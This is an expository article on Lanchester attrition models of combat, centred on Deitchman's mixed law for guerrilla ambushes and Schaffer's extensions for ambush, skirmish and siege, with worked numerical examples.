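# The Deitchman guerrilla model and mixed Lanchester laws for ambush and insurgency

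## Aimed fire, area fire and Lanchester's two laws

Lanchester's laws are two mathematical rules that relate the sizes of two fighting forces to the losses each inflicts on the other. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester used them in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), which largely collects his magazine articles from 1914, to show why a commander should keep his forces together. Military analysts have since built many combat models on them. In 1962 the American defence analyst S. J. Deitchman published one for guerrilla war. In his model, one side can see its targets, while the other can only fire into the area where its enemy is hiding.

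Under the square law, the better known of the two, a force's fighting strength grows with the square of its numbers. If its soldiers are as good as the enemy's, an army that outnumbers them ten to one is a hundred times as strong and should win quickly. The square law therefore makes it hard to explain why guerrillas have often held out against regular armies many times their size, and have sometimes beaten them. According to Taylor (1980), in *Lanchester-Type Models of Warfare*, Deitchman wanted to explain why the ratio of regulars to guerrillas in such wars is so high.

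An attrition model reduces a fight to the sizes of the two forces and the rates at which they shrink. R is the number of regulars, the exposed force, and G is the number of guerrillas, the hidden force, counting only people still able to fight. Two constants, the attrition coefficients, combine the effects of weapons, training, terrain and cover. The coefficient g is the rate at which one guerrilla disables regulars, and r is the rate at which one regular disables guerrillas.

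The results are averages. A real force loses whole people at irregular moments, but in the equations R changes smoothly and can equal 83.7, which makes sense as the mean of many fights begun on the same terms. Taylor lists the other general assumptions: all members of a side are equally dangerous and equally vulnerable, everyone is within range of everyone on the other side, and each side spreads its fire evenly. The square law and the linear law differ in how much a shooter knows about where the enemy is.

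### Aimed fire and the square law

Suppose first that the two forces can see each other. A rifleman picks an enemy who is still in action, fires until he hits, and turns to the next. This is aimed fire. So long as targets are easy to find, it makes no difference to him how many there are, since a man with twenty enemies in view can still shoot at only one of them at a time. Each side's losses therefore depend only on the number of people shooting at it:

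R' = −gG

G' = −rR

The prime means change per unit of time. If each of 60 guerrillas disables one regular every 100 minutes, the regulars at first lose 0.6 men per minute, and this rate drops as the number of guerrillas falls.

Finding the winner does not require solving for time. Dividing the first equation by the second gives dR/dG = gG/(rR), which rearranges to rR dR = gG dG. Integrating both sides gives

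rR² − gG² = constant

MacKay (2005) points out in *Lanchester combat models* that the difference between rR² and gG² cannot change sign because it is constant, so only one of the two forces can reach zero. If rR² is larger than gG² at the start, the guerrillas run out. Each term is one side's fighting strength, which is its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers.

If 100 regulars fight 60 equally effective guerrillas under the square law, the coefficients cancel, and 100² − 60² = 6,400, which is 80². So 80 regulars are still in action when the last guerrilla falls, a loss of 20. If each fighter disables one enemy per 100 minutes of shooting, the full solution shows that the fight lasts about 69 minutes.

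*Aggregated Combat Models* (Caldwell, Hartman and colleagues, 2022) explains why the square law squares the number of soldiers. An extra soldier shoots at the enemy and also draws some of the fire that would otherwise have gone to his comrades, while a better rifle only improves the shooting. This is why it is so hard to make up for numbers with quality. In an example of MacKay's, a force whose members are three times as effective still loses to one with twice as many people. It would need to be more than four times as effective to win, and a force outnumbered ten to one would need to be more than a hundred times as effective.

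Lanchester cared most about what this meant for a divided force. If two equally good forces of 1,000 meet all at once, they destroy each other. In an example from Lanchester that Taylor works through, one of them instead arrives in two halves. The united force loses 134 people destroying the first 500, and its 866 survivors lose another 159 destroying the second 500, which leaves 707.

### Area fire and the linear law

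Now suppose that neither side can see the other. Each knows roughly what ground the enemy occupies and fires into it at random. This is area fire, and with it the number of targets does matter, because a shot into a crowded wood is more likely to hit somebody than a shot into a nearly empty one. Losses depend on the number of shooters and also on the number of people there to be hit:

R' = −gRG

G' = −rRG

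Although the letters are the same, r is now the rate at which one regular disables guerrillas *per guerrilla present*, and g changes in the same way, so values from the aimed-fire equations can't be reused here. Taylor writes the coefficient as the product of the shooter's rate of fire, the chance that a hit disables, and the vulnerable area of one target divided by the area the whole force occupies. If a man exposes half a square metre and his unit lies somewhere in a hectare, a random shot has one chance in 20,000 of hitting him, and about one in 330 of hitting any of 60 such men. Spreading the same 60 men over two hectares halves the chance of a hit, but dispersal doesn't give the same protection against an enemy who can see them.

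Dividing one equation by the other now removes R and G altogether. What remains is dR/dG = g/r, and integrating gives

rR − gG = constant

Under area fire, fighting strength is proportional to numbers rather than to their square. The 100 regulars and 60 guerrillas of equal effectiveness lose people one for one, leaving 40 regulars. The regulars therefore lose 60 people, instead of the 20 they would lose under aimed fire. Strictly, the fight never ends, because area fire becomes less effective as the targets thin out. The number of guerrillas approaches zero without reaching it, while the number of regulars approaches 40.

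The gap between the laws grows as a commander commits more people. Caldwell and colleagues tabulate what it costs to destroy an equally effective force of 100:

| Force committed | Losses under the square law | Losses under the linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 27 | 100 |
| 300 | 17 | 100 |
| 500 | 10 | 100 |

The larger of two equally effective sides wins under both laws, but sending more men reduces its losses only under the square law. Lanchester thought that battles with swords and axes had also followed the linear law, since each man fought one opponent and the rest had to wait. Under the linear law, a force outnumbered ten to one must be a little over ten times as effective as its enemy to win, compared with a little over a hundred times under the square law.

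Which law applies depends on more than the kind of weapon. The linear law holds for area fire only if the hidden force keeps occupying the same ground as it shrinks. If the survivors instead close up, keeping their density constant, and the enemy's fire follows them, each shot remains as likely to hit as it was at the start, and area fire produces the equations of the square law. Taylor gives this as a second way the square law can arise. The linear law can also arise in a second way, which matters more for guerrilla war.

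### Aimed fire at people who are hard to find

A rifleman takes time T to find a target and time s to hit it once found, so he disables 1/(T + s) enemies per unit of time. If T is fixed, or short enough to ignore, this rate is constant and the square law follows as before.

In 1959 the analyst H. Brackney considered what happens when T is not fixed. He supposed that search time is inversely proportional to the density of targets, so that finding one of a few people takes longer than finding one of many on the same ground. For G guerrillas spread over an area A this means T = kA/G, where k measures how hard the search is. One regular then disables guerrillas at the rate

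1/(kA/G + s)

If searching takes far longer than shooting, s hardly matters and the rate is about G/(kA). Multiplying by the number of regulars, R, gives G' = −rRG, with r = 1/(kA). This is the same term as in the linear law, even though every shot is aimed.

Some invented figures show how good the approximation is. Suppose a soldier takes ten minutes on average to find one of 60 hidden men and another minute to hit him, for a total of eleven minutes. When 30 men are left, the search takes twenty minutes and the total is twenty-one, so halving the number of targets has nearly halved the rate at which he disables them. If the hidden men stand up and run across a field, the search takes seconds. The minute of shooting then takes up almost all the time, and the rate barely depends on how many men there are.

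The linear term has two different sources, and an analyst could not tell from casualty figures alone which was at work. The source affects how a side can improve its results. Soldiers shelling a wood do better by firing more shells per minute, but soldiers searching it gain almost nothing from a faster or more accurate rifle, because r = 1/(kA) does not depend on rate of fire or accuracy. They can raise r only by searching faster or by confining the enemy to less ground, so this case is harder for an army with excellent weapons but poor information.

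Brackney considered an assault on a prepared position. The defenders immediately spot attackers crossing open ground, while the attackers must search for defenders under cover. Taylor explains that the attackers' losses therefore follow the aimed-fire law and the defenders' losses follow the linear law. Deitchman applied this mixture to the ambush.

### What the equations leave out

Taylor lists twenty shortcomings of Lanchester's original models. The forces do not move, so the range is fixed and the coefficients stay constant. No reinforcements arrive. Nobody surrenders, deserts or takes cover, and morale has no effect. Commanders make no decisions once the shooting starts. Lanchester also gave no way to predict r and g from the weapons and terrain, so a user who wants numbers rather than a general lesson about concentration has to get the coefficients from somewhere else.

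The equations also assume that fighting continues until one side has nobody left, which rarely happens in real engagements. Herbert Weiss, an American analyst, observed that retreat begins when casualties approach about ten per cent. Modellers usually account for this by adding a breakpoint, the fraction of its initial strength at which a side stops fighting, and this can change the winner. In the earlier square-law example of 100 regulars against 60 guerrillas, the guerrillas would be wiped out in a fight to the finish. But if the regulars withdraw once they are down to 90 and the guerrillas fight on until they have lost half their people, the guerrillas win, because 41 of them are still in action when the regulars withdraw.

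The equations also leave out chance. Taylor finds that they track the average course of a fight well except when numbers are small, and guerrilla actions are often small. If two people fight one, and all three are equally good shots with targets in plain view, the pair always win under the square law. If casualties fall at random, however, the lone fighter is hit first only two times in three. Otherwise the fight becomes an even duel, so the lone fighter wins one time in six.

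Whether real battles follow either law is a separate matter, and people raised it almost as soon as the laws existed. In Russia M. Osipov, about whom next to nothing is known, published the same equations in 1915, and his translators believe that he had not seen Lanchester's work. Osipov, in *The Influence of the Numerical Strength of Engaged Forces in Their Casualties* (translated 1995), went on to compare them with past battles and found that raising numbers to the power 3/2 fitted better than squaring them. That would leave about 66 of the 100 regulars, between the 80 of the square law and the 40 of the linear law. Later historical studies did not settle on any clear relation between numbers and losses, as Kirkpatrick notes in *How Important are Superior Numbers?*

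## The mixed law: equations for a hidden force against an exposed one

In an ambush, one side can aim and the other cannot. A column of regulars moves along a road in plain sight while guerrillas under cover pick their targets. The startled regulars can only fire back into the general area the shots came from. Deitchman (1962), in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare*, represented this situation by taking one equation from each of Lanchester's laws:

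R' = −gG

G' = −rRG

Under the mixed law, losses among the regulars follow the aimed-fire rule and losses among the guerrillas follow the area-fire rule. With time in minutes, g is the number of regulars that one guerrilla disables per minute, and r is the chance per minute that one regular disables any particular guerrilla. Comparing g with r directly does not show which side has the better soldiers, because r also depends on the size of the hiding place.

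### The break-even force

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time, as before, and this time G cancels as well:

dR/dG = g/(rR)

This is the number of regulars lost for each guerrilla disabled. It does not depend on how many guerrillas there are, and it falls as the number of regulars rises, so 100 regulars pay half as much for each guerrilla as 50 do. Rearranging gives rR dR = g dG. Integrating both sides gives rR²/2 − gG = constant, and doubling this gives

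rR² − 2gG = constant

The regulars' fighting strength therefore grows with the square of their numbers, while the guerrillas' grows in proportion to theirs. The 2 comes from integrating R, which gives R²/2. Under the square law the halves on both sides cancelled, but here only the regulars' side has one.

The fight is exactly balanced when the two terms are equal at the start. Solving for R gives the break-even force:

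R* = √(2gG/r)

If the regulars start with R₀ people and R₀ is larger than R*, they win with √(R₀² − R*²) people left. If R₀ is smaller than R*, the guerrillas win with G₀ − rR₀²/(2g) of their original G₀ left. Slavík and Švígler (2026) give these formulas in *Optimal Allocation in Combat Models with Multiple Battlefields* and note that defeated regulars disappear in a finite time, while defeated guerrillas only dwindle towards zero.

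### How the fight ends

The difference arises because each regular who falls leaves the others in more danger. The guerrillas can see who is still standing, so they turn their fire on the remaining regulars, each of whom faces a risk of gG/R per minute. As long as some guerrillas survive, this risk rises without limit as R shrinks, so the last few regulars fall quickly.

The regulars cannot shift their fire in this way. They don't know whether they have hit anyone, so they keep firing at ground where men have already fallen. Each guerrilla's risk is rR per minute, however few guerrillas remain. If the regulars are winning, their number settles at some final value and this risk becomes constant. The guerrillas then lose the same fraction of their number every minute, so their number never reaches zero.

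The full solution shows the same thing. Using the conserved quantity to eliminate G from the first equation leaves an equation in R alone. If the guerrillas are going to win, let c² = R*² − R₀². Then R' = −(r/2)(R² + c²), which has the solution

R(t) = c tan(θ − rct/2), where tan θ = R₀/c

This reaches zero at time 2θ/(rc). If the regulars are going to win, let s be the number of them who will survive. Then

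R(t) = s coth(φ + rst/2), where coth φ = R₀/s

The hyperbolic cotangent, coth, falls towards 1 without reaching it, so R falls towards s. The number of guerrillas eventually shrinks by a factor of e^(−rs) in each unit of time. In an exactly balanced fight, both sides keep shrinking forever.

These are averages. In a real fight, the last guerrilla falls at a definite moment, but the long tail in the average means he may fall late, and until then he keeps shooting at people he can see.

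### Two ambushers against twenty-five men

To put numbers into the equations, g and r have to come from the weapons and the ground. For rifle fire the simplest choice is

g = (a guerrilla's rate of fire) × p

r = (a regular's rate of fire) × a/A

Here p is the chance that an aimed shot disables a regular, a is the exposed area of a guerrilla's body, and A is the area where the guerrillas are hiding. Taylor specifies that the second formula applies only when the regulars fire into the area the guerrillas actually occupy. If they spread the same shots over twice that area, r halves.

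Both areas are measured from the shooter's point of view. For men firing rifles from a road, A is closer to the face of a hedge or tree line than to the ground behind it. For shells falling from above, A is the area of the ground.

Taylor illustrates Deitchman's argument with a very small ambush. An aimed shot disables a regular one time in ten. A guerrilla using the available cover exposes about one square foot, and two guerrillas hide somewhere in 1,600 square feet, which would be a strip of undergrowth 200 feet long and 8 feet high. If everyone fires at the same rate, that rate cancels, and

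2g/r = 2 × 0.1 × 1,600/1 = 320

The break-even force against two guerrillas is then √(320 × 2), or 25.3, so two hidden guerrillas can destroy 25 regulars. If the regulars could see the guerrillas and each man on both sides scored hits at the same rate, the square law would apply and two guerrillas would match only two regulars. Hiding therefore multiplies the number of regulars they can match by more than twelve.

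Suppose, for illustration, that everyone fires ten rounds a minute. Each guerrilla then disables one regular a minute, so g = 1, and r = 10/1,600, or 1/160. Against 20 regulars, the two guerrillas win in about 19 minutes, with an average of 0.75 of a guerrilla left. Against 25 regulars, the fight is so evenly balanced that it lasts almost two hours. The last regular would by then have fired well over a thousand rounds, so the fight would probably have ended earlier because ammunition or patience ran out.

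Early casualties are a poor guide to the result. In the first minute of the fight against 20 regulars, the regulars lose 10 per cent of their number per minute and the guerrillas 12.5 per cent, yet the guerrillas go on to win. Each regular who falls makes every guerrilla safer and puts the remaining regulars in more danger, while each guerrilla who falls makes the regulars safer but doesn't increase the danger to the remaining guerrillas. In an exactly balanced fight, the guerrillas' percentage loss rate is twice the regulars' throughout.

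With only two people on one side, chance matters a good deal. If casualties fall at random at these same average rates, the next person hit is a guerrilla with probability R/(R + 160). Multiplying out the possibilities gives the two guerrillas about a 41 per cent chance of beating 25 regulars in a fight to the finish, even odds against 23, and a 63 per cent chance against 20. The break-even force therefore slightly overstates the guerrillas' strength here.

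### What extra people buy each side

A larger regular force loses fewer people, much as it does under the square law. In the example with two guerrillas, a force of 30 regulars wins but loses about 14 people, a force of 50 loses about 7, and a force of 100 loses about 3.

The guerrillas, by contrast, lose rR₀²/(2g) people when they win, however many they start with. Against twenty regulars, they lose an average of 1.25 people whether two or eight of them are hiding in the same 1,600 square feet. Eight guerrillas finish the fight in under three minutes instead of nineteen, but the regulars' random shots have four times as many people to hit, and the two effects cancel. The percentage loss does fall, from 63 to 16 per cent. Taylor reports Deitchman's more general observation that a winner can reduce his fractional loss by committing more men at the start. Adding guerrillas reduces only their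 fractional loss, unless the extra men also occupy extra ground.

### How far the result depends on the hiding area

The area of 1,600 square feet is the least certain number in the example, and it varies most from place to place. With everything else fixed, R* grows with its square root:

| Hiding area (square feet) | 2g/r | Regulars matched by 2 guerrillas |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 6 |
| 400 | 80 | 13 |
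| 1,600 | 320 | 25 |
| 6,400 | 1,280 | 51 |
| 25,600 | 5,120 | 101 |

Quadrupling the area doubles the number of regulars that the same two men can match. Because of the square root, an estimate of the area that is wrong by a factor of four makes R* wrong by only a factor of two. The same holds for the other quantities in 2g/r. If guerrillas lie lower and expose a quarter of a square foot instead of one, they gain as much as they would by hiding in four times the area. If the regulars throw themselves flat and an aimed shot succeeds one time in forty rather than one in ten, R* drops from 25 to 13.

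*Analytic Modeling of Insurgencies* (Kress, 2014) presents a version in which the insurgents hide among civilians rather than in vegetation, and the size of the population replaces the hiding area. Insurgent losses are proportional to the number of government troops multiplied by the insurgents' share of the population. The break-even force then grows with the square root of the population. Moving the same band from a town of 10,000 people to a city of a million would multiply by ten the number of troops it could match, if all else stayed the same. That is a strong assumption, because in a city, unlike in a wood, shots that miss the insurgents may hit civilians, and the two equations don't include the effects of that.

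### Does a larger ambush need more ground?

The break-even force, R* = √(2gG/r), grows with the square root of the number of guerrillas only if r stays the same when more guerrillas join, which means that they all squeeze into the original hiding place. If they instead take more ground, at the example's density of 800 square feet per guerrilla, then A = 800G and 2g/r = 160G. The break-even force is then √(160G²), or about 12.6G, which is directly proportional to the number of guerrillas.

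| Guerrillas | R* if all share 1,600 square feet | Regulars per guerrilla | R* at 800 square feet each | Regulars per guerrilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 12.6 | 25 | 12.6 |
| 8 | 51 | 6.3 | 101 | 12.6 |
| 32 | 101 | 3.2 | 405 | 12.6 |
| 128 | 202 | 1.6 | 1,619 | 12.6 |

The two assumptions give the same result for two guerrillas, but their results differ eightfold for 128. Applying the mixed law to a large force therefore involves an assumption about whether the guerrillas' area grows with their numbers, even if it is unstated. Guerrillas do best per head in tiny groups if the area is fixed, but group size doesn't affect the ratio if the area is proportional to their numbers.

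Real ambushes probably lie between the two. No commander would put 128 men into a space 40 feet square. But if the cover is a strip 8 feet high and each guerrilla has 800 square feet of it, 32 guerrillas need 3,200 feet, about a kilometre, and 128 need nearly four kilometres. Most of the 128 would then have no regulars within range. The model assumes that every fighter is within range of every opponent, so the last column cannot be extended indefinitely.

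In the right-hand columns, the guerrillas choose their ground according to their initial numbers and stay spread over it as they take losses. If the survivors close up instead, and the regulars' fire follows them, each random shot keeps the same one-in-800 chance of hitting somebody. The guerrillas' losses then no longer depend on G, and the equations return to the square law, as in the earlier constant-density case. The break-even force becomes G√(0.1 × 800), or about 8.9 regulars per guerrilla, which is lower by a factor of √2 than the 12.6 needed when the guerrillas stay spread out.

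### Where area fire stops being area fire

The term −rRG has no upper limit. Doubling the number of guerrillas in the same area doubles their losses, however crowded they already are. This cannot hold at every density if each round can disable only one target, because losses would eventually exceed the number of rounds fired.

Armstrong (2015), in *The Salvo Combat Model with Area Fire*, gives an explicit limit for the area-fire equations. He divides the target area into plots, each the size of the area that one weapon affects, and assumes that no two targets share a plot. If there are 20 plots and 5 targets, a quarter of the rounds are heading for an occupied plot. With 20 targets, all of them are, so knowing where the targets are no longer helps the shooter. Beyond that point, Armstrong advises switching to the aimed-fire equations.

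If each man exposes one square foot, rifle fire reaches the limit only when 1,600 men occupy the 1,600 square feet and every random bullet hits one. But hiding loses its advantage at much smaller numbers. At 160 men, a random shot into the cover has a one-in-ten chance of hitting somebody, the same as an aimed shot in the example. At 320 men, the break-even force is also 320, so the hidden side can match only an equal force. Larger weapons lower the limit. If each shell affected 100 square feet, the same ground would have only 16 plots, and the linear term would overstate the losses of any force with more than 16 separate targets.

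This limit does not apply to a shell that disables everyone within its radius, but the linear formula becomes inaccurate if the shell covers much of the hiding place. If each shell has probability q of disabling a given man, his chance of surviving n shells is (1 − q)ⁿ. When shells land at regular intervals, the exact coefficient is therefore the rate of fire multiplied by −ln(1 − q), and the linear formula uses q in place of −ln(1 − q). Taylor accepts this substitution up to q = 0.2, where the error is about a tenth. At q = 0.5 the exact value is nearly 40 per cent larger.

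The search-time version of the term also fails for dense forces, because the aimed-fire rule applies again when targets are easy to find. The mixed law works best when the hidden force is sparse, as it is when a few guerrillas have a lot of cover.

### The hidden side may be attacking or defending

The equations apply whether the hidden force is attacking or defending. The mixed law appeared in print three years before Deitchman's paper, with the roles reversed. In *The Dynamics of Military Combat*, written at the aerospace company Convair, Brackney (1959) obtains it for an assault on a prepared position, with the defenders under cover. Taylor knows of nobody who considered this combination earlier.

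| | Hidden side (G) | Exposed side (R) |
|---|---|---|
| Brackney's assault | Defends | Attacks |
| Deitchman's ambush | Attacks | Moves through the area and is attacked |

The equations are the same in both cases, but r has a different source in each. In the assault it comes from the time attackers spend searching, and in the ambush from the small chance that a random shot hits.

It is easy to confuse which side uses aimed fire. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019), a study of the Battle of Kursk, describes Deitchman's ambush model as one in which the attacker uses area fire against a defender using aimed fire. Deitchman's attackers use aimed fire, and the arrangement the paper describes is Brackney's. Assigning the equations by who attacks would therefore give the guerrillas' advantage to the column on the road. With the figures above, the two guerrillas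 would become the exposed side and fewer than one hidden regular would match them, which is wrong by a factor of more than a hundred.

The law applies to any hidden force, not only to guerrillas or attackers. MacKay suggests placing tanks or guns just inside the edge of a wood, well spread out and disguised, so that an enemy who comes into their view has to fire without aiming. He notes that if the enemy later learns to aim, the scattered guns may have to fight a few at a time, so they need a way to regroup quickly. Regular troops can also lie in wait on a trail that guerrillas use. G then stands for the soldiers and R for the guerrillas, and two soldiers can match 25 guerrillas. Taylor lists this among Deitchman's conclusions, calling ambushes a powerful tool for the government side.

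### A small force with many targets

A small force can also beat a large one without hiding. MacKay imagines a few highly effective fighters facing a great many poorly equipped ones, with everybody in view. There are so many targets at first that the small force finds them instantly, and its rate of success drops as they thin out. The large force, meanwhile, cannot bring its numbers to bear. He writes

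R' = −gGR/R₀

G' = −rG

where R is now the large force and G the small one. The number of regulars has disappeared from the second equation. It is as if each member of the small force had to deal with only one opponent at a time, however many stood behind him. The small force therefore decays as G₀e^(−rt), and the large one is down to

R = R₀ exp[−(gG₀/(rR₀)) (1 − e^(−rt))]

Suppose 1,000 people fight 10, and each of the 10 is 300 times as effective as an opponent. Under the ordinary square law, the strengths are 1,000,000 and 30,000, and the large force wins with a loss of about 15. In MacKay's version, the large force has fallen from 1,000 to 223 by the time the small force has lost 5. The outcome in this version depends on whether gG₀ is much larger than rR₀, which is the comparison from the linear law.

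MacKay claims only that the small force wins the early stages. As the larger force thins, its remaining members can all find somebody to shoot at, and he switches to the square law. If the switch comes when 223 people face 5, the 223 still win, with about 205 left. But an army that has lost more than three-quarters of its people might already have stopped fighting.

MacKay's small force resembles a technically superior army surrounded by a badly armed crowd more than it resembles guerrillas. In his equations, a larger crowd does the small force no extra harm while the crowding lasts, whereas in the mixed law each extra regular increases the hidden side's losses, although inefficiently, and enough regulars will always overwhelm it.

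### Fire in salvos

The mixed law treats fire as a continuous stream of small shots, but missiles arrive in batches, and the target may shoot some of them down. Naval analysts therefore use the salvo model, in which each side launches a volley, intercepts part of the enemy's, and loses units to the missiles that get through. Armstrong builds a mixed version of this model, motivated by the case of a fleet near a hostile coast where truck-mounted missile launchers are hidden ashore. The launcher crews can locate the ships precisely, while the ships' crews know only roughly where the launchers are.

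Armstrong treats an exchange as balanced when both sides lose the same fraction of their units in one salvo. If the two sides rely on interception and toughness to a similar extent, the square of the number of exposed units must then be proportional to the number of hidden ones. Deitchman's conserved quantity has the same pattern, although Armstrong's model describes a quite different kind of weapon. Deitchman's factor of 2 is missing because Armstrong compares losses in one exchange, while Deitchman compares forces fighting to the end. As in the mixed law, the advantage of being hidden shrinks as the forces grow and the targets become denser.

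Armstrong's numerical example uses invented values. Each ship fires six missiles, can intercept two, and takes two hits to disable. Each launcher fires four missiles, is protected against one incoming missile, and takes one hit to disable. The launchers are hidden among 20 possible locations. Four ships are then evenly matched with 2.4 launchers, and each side loses a fifth of its units. Five ships are evenly matched with 3.75 launchers, so 25% more ships require over 50% more launchers to match them. If five ships meet five launchers, the launchers disable all five ships in one salvo and lose half their own number.

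Interception adds a threshold that the mixed law lacks. In Deitchman's equations, even a single regular firing blindly does a little damage on average. In Armstrong's example, three ships do none, because their 18 missiles, spread over 20 locations, average less than one per location, and the defences can stop that many. A force must exceed 3.3 ships to put any launcher at risk.

The ships can avoid this by attacking only part of the area. Armstrong works out how many locations a salvo of a given size should cover, and for 18 missiles his rule gives nine of the 20. Each of the nine is then attacked by two missiles. The defence stops one, and the other destroys any launcher there. On average the three ships destroy 45 per cent of the launchers instead of none. Concentrating fire in this way would not help the riflemen on the road. Firing at half the undergrowth doubles the danger to a guerrilla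 in that half and removes it for one in the other, so if the riflemen have no idea which half to choose, the average danger to a guerrilla stays the same.

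## How surprise wears off: Schaffer's model of an ambush

In Deitchman's model of an ambush, the regulars stay as exposed as they were at the start and fire blindly until one side is gone. Real troops take cover, and the survivors start to work out where the shots are coming from. Schaffer (1967) added both changes to the equations in *Lanchester Models of Guerrilla Engagements*.

Marvin Schaffer worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He outlined his approach in *Lanchester Models for Phase II Insurgency* (1965) and published later work in a journal as *Lanchester Models of Guerrilla Engagements* (1968). Phase II is the middle stage of an insurgency, when the insurgents fight more often but still in small groups. A typical fight in the model involves about 100 men and happens in isolation, without ground reinforcements. Neither side runs out of ammunition.

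Schaffer distinguishes three kinds of engagement. In a skirmish, both sides use aimed fire from the start and surprise plays little part. In an ambush, one side starts hidden and the other exposed, but this changes as the fight goes on. In a siege, the attackers bombard a fixed position and may then assault it.

### From the mixed law to the square law

The first change in the ambush is that the regulars take cover. An aimed shot is more likely to hit a man who shows more of himself, so g is proportional to the area a(t) that each regular exposes at time t:

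a(t) = a∞/(1 − e^(−αt−β))

Here a∞ is the area a regular still exposes once he has found the best cover available, α sets how quickly he gets there, and β sets how exposed he is at the start. Schaffer uses α = 6.2 per minute and β = 0.1. With these values, a regular starts about ten times as exposed as he will eventually be and has about 95 per cent of his final cover within half a minute.

The second change is slower and turns out to matter more. The regulars begin with area fire and gradually shift to aimed fire:

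G' = −[r₁G e^(−γt) + r₂(1 − e^(−γt))]R

The symbols are:

- r₁ is the area-fire coefficient, the r of the mixed law.
- r₂ is the aimed-fire coefficient, the rate at which one regular disables guerrillas once he can see them.
- γ is the speed of the shift from area fire to aimed fire, per minute.
- t is the time in minutes since the ambush began.

At the start e^(−γt) is 1, which leaves G' = −r₁RG, as in Deitchman's model. Much later it is close to 0, which leaves G' = −r₂R, so both sides are using aimed fire and the square law applies. In between, the regulars' fire is a weighted mixture of unaimed and aimed fire.

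Few people could guess a value for γ directly. Schaffer instead supposes that after T minutes the regulars have reached a fraction f of their eventual effectiveness. If their area fire is weak enough to ignore, this means

γ = −ln(1 − f)/T

Regulars who recover 40 per cent within 5 minutes have a γ of 0.10 per minute, and those who take 15 minutes have a γ of 0.034.

Because the coefficients now depend on time, the equations no longer have a conserved quantity like the one that gave the break-even force. *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare* (2025) notes that time-dependent attrition rates make such a system non-autonomous, meaning that its behaviour depends on time as well as on the sizes of the forces. For example, 80 regulars facing 45 guerrillas are in a much better position in the fifteenth minute than in the second minute. Finding out who wins requires solving the equations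 numerically, which RAND did by computer.

### What the shift costs the guerrillas

In the ambush calculations, each of the 50 guerrillas disables 0.06 regulars per minute once the regulars have taken cover, for a total of three per minute. A regular who can aim is equally effective. A regular firing blindly at all 50 guerrillas is at best one-fiftieth as effective, which makes r₁ equal to 0.000024.

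If the regulars never learned to aim, the mixed law would apply throughout, and the break-even force would be

R* = √(2 × 0.06 × 50/0.000024) = 500

So 50 guerrillas could match 500 regulars. Schaffer also modeled regulars whose blind fire was a hundred times weaker still, which would raise the number needed to match the guerrillas to 5,000. Yet in his results, 100 regulars can beat the 50 guerrillas if the regulars keep their discipline and learn to aim quickly enough.

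Schaffer found that the hundredfold difference in blind fire had little effect on who won or how long the fight lasted, as long as the ambushers kept their discipline. Even at the stronger value, 100 regulars firing blindly disable only about one guerrilla every eight minutes, so weakening that fire saves very few guerrillas. The size of the hiding place matters much less in this model than how long the guerrillas stay hidden, whereas in Deitchman's model it largely decides the outcome because it sets r.

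### Desertion, surrender and supporting weapons

Lanchester's soldiers leave the fight only when somebody hits them. Schaffer adds people who run away or surrender, and casualties from supporting weapons such as artillery. For the ambush, his equations become

R' = −(1 + d)(gG + S_R) − c_R(G/R − 1)²

G' = −r(t)R − S_G − c_G(R/G − 1)²

Here r(t) is the expression in square brackets in the earlier equation. S_R and S_G are the numbers of regulars and guerrillas that the other side's supporting weapons disable per minute.

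The number d is how many regulars desert or surrender for each one hit. If d is 0.5, one more regular deserts or surrenders for every two hit. The terms with c_R and c_G represent people who leave because their side is outnumbered, so each term applies only while that side is the smaller one. With c = 1, a side outnumbered two to one loses one person per minute in this way, and a side outnumbered three to one loses four.

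The same term can also represent a deliberate withdrawal, in which some guerrillas leave while the rest hold off the regulars. In the ambush calculations, Schaffer sets c_G to zero for the first ten minutes, because ambushers have little reason to leave while their plan is working.

The formula for desertions caused by being outnumbered is crude. It depends only on the ratio of the forces, so 5 men facing 10 lose one man per minute to desertion, just as 50 men facing 100 do. The desertion rate also grows without limit as the weaker side shrinks, so the last few men desert almost at once.

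Supporting weapons use area fire. If the guerrillas are scattered at random over an area, S_G = uG, where u is the weapons' rate of fire times the area one round affects, divided by the area the guerrillas occupy. Supporting fire can also make enemy riflemen less effective by making them keep their heads down.

### The skirmish and the siege

Schaffer's model of a skirmish, which involves no surprise, follows the square law with terms added for desertion and supporting weapons. When 75 men fought 50 without supporting weapons, the larger side won in all 36 combinations of effectiveness and discipline that Schaffer tried. Desertion changed how long the fight lasted, but not who won.

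That result depends partly on the range of values he chose. Under the square law, a side outnumbered 1.5 to 1 has to be more than 2.25 times as effective to win, and in his runs neither side was ever more than twice as effective as the other, even after counting the deserters each casualty caused. At 65 against 50, the threshold is only 1.69, and the smaller side did win when it was twice as effective. It would lose that advantage if being outnumbered caused enough of its people to desert, which in this case requires a c of about 4.

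Supporting fire for the outnumbered side had more effect. When it came from the start, it changed the winner in one case if the 75 men were widely spread (u = 0.02 per minute) and in every case if they occupied a tenth of that ground (u = 0.2 per minute). Delaying the fire by five minutes restored the original winner in six of these ten cases.

Events happen in a different order in a siege. During the bombardment, the attackers try to destroy the defenders' supporting weapons, and Schaffer assumes that only the attackers know roughly where the other side's weapons are. In his example, the defenders lose 17 per cent of their people in a ten-minute bombardment, and the attackers lose between 7 and 13 per cent.

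If an assault follows, Schaffer uses Brackney's version of the mixed law, with the defenders as the hidden side. Once the attackers break into the position and fight hand to hand, he switches to the linear law. His model therefore changes from the mixed law to the square law in an ambush, and to the linear law in a siege.

### How quickly the regulars must recover

In the main ambush calculations, neither side has supporting weapons. The regulars recover to 10, 20 or 40 per cent of the ambushers' effectiveness within 5, 10 or 15 minutes. These are also percentages of the regulars' own eventual effectiveness, since the two sides end up equally effective.

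Against 50 ambushers, 100 regulars with perfect discipline win if they recover 40 per cent within 15 minutes, or 20 per cent within 5. With 75 regulars, they need 40 per cent within 5 minutes. With 50 regulars, they always lose. Converting these conditions into values of γ makes them easier to compare:

| Regulars against 50 ambushers | Slowest recovery with which disciplined regulars reliably win | γ per minute | Time until the shift to aimed fire is half complete |
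|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% within 15 minutes | 0.034 | 20 minutes |
| 75 | 40% within 5 minutes | 0.10 | 7 minutes |
| 50 | None | None | None |

The other winning condition for 100 regulars, 20 per cent within 5 minutes, corresponds to a γ of 0.045, a slightly faster recovery than the one in the table.

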